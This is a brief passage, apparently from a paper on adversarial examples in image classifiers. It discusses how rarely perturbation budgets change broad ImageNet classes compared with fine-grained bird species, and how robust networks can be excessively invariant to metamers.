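This problem is probably rare for broad ImageNet classes within the usual perturbation budgets, since turning a dog into a cat takes a much larger change. It is more likely to matter for closely related bird species that differ only in small marks. This favours the explanations based on simpler features and the choice of norm over the one based on natural concepts.

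Networks can also be too invariant far outside the training budget, where adversarial training doesn't directly constrain them. For example, even a robust network can give the same class to a photograph of an object and to a metamer in which people can't recognise the object.
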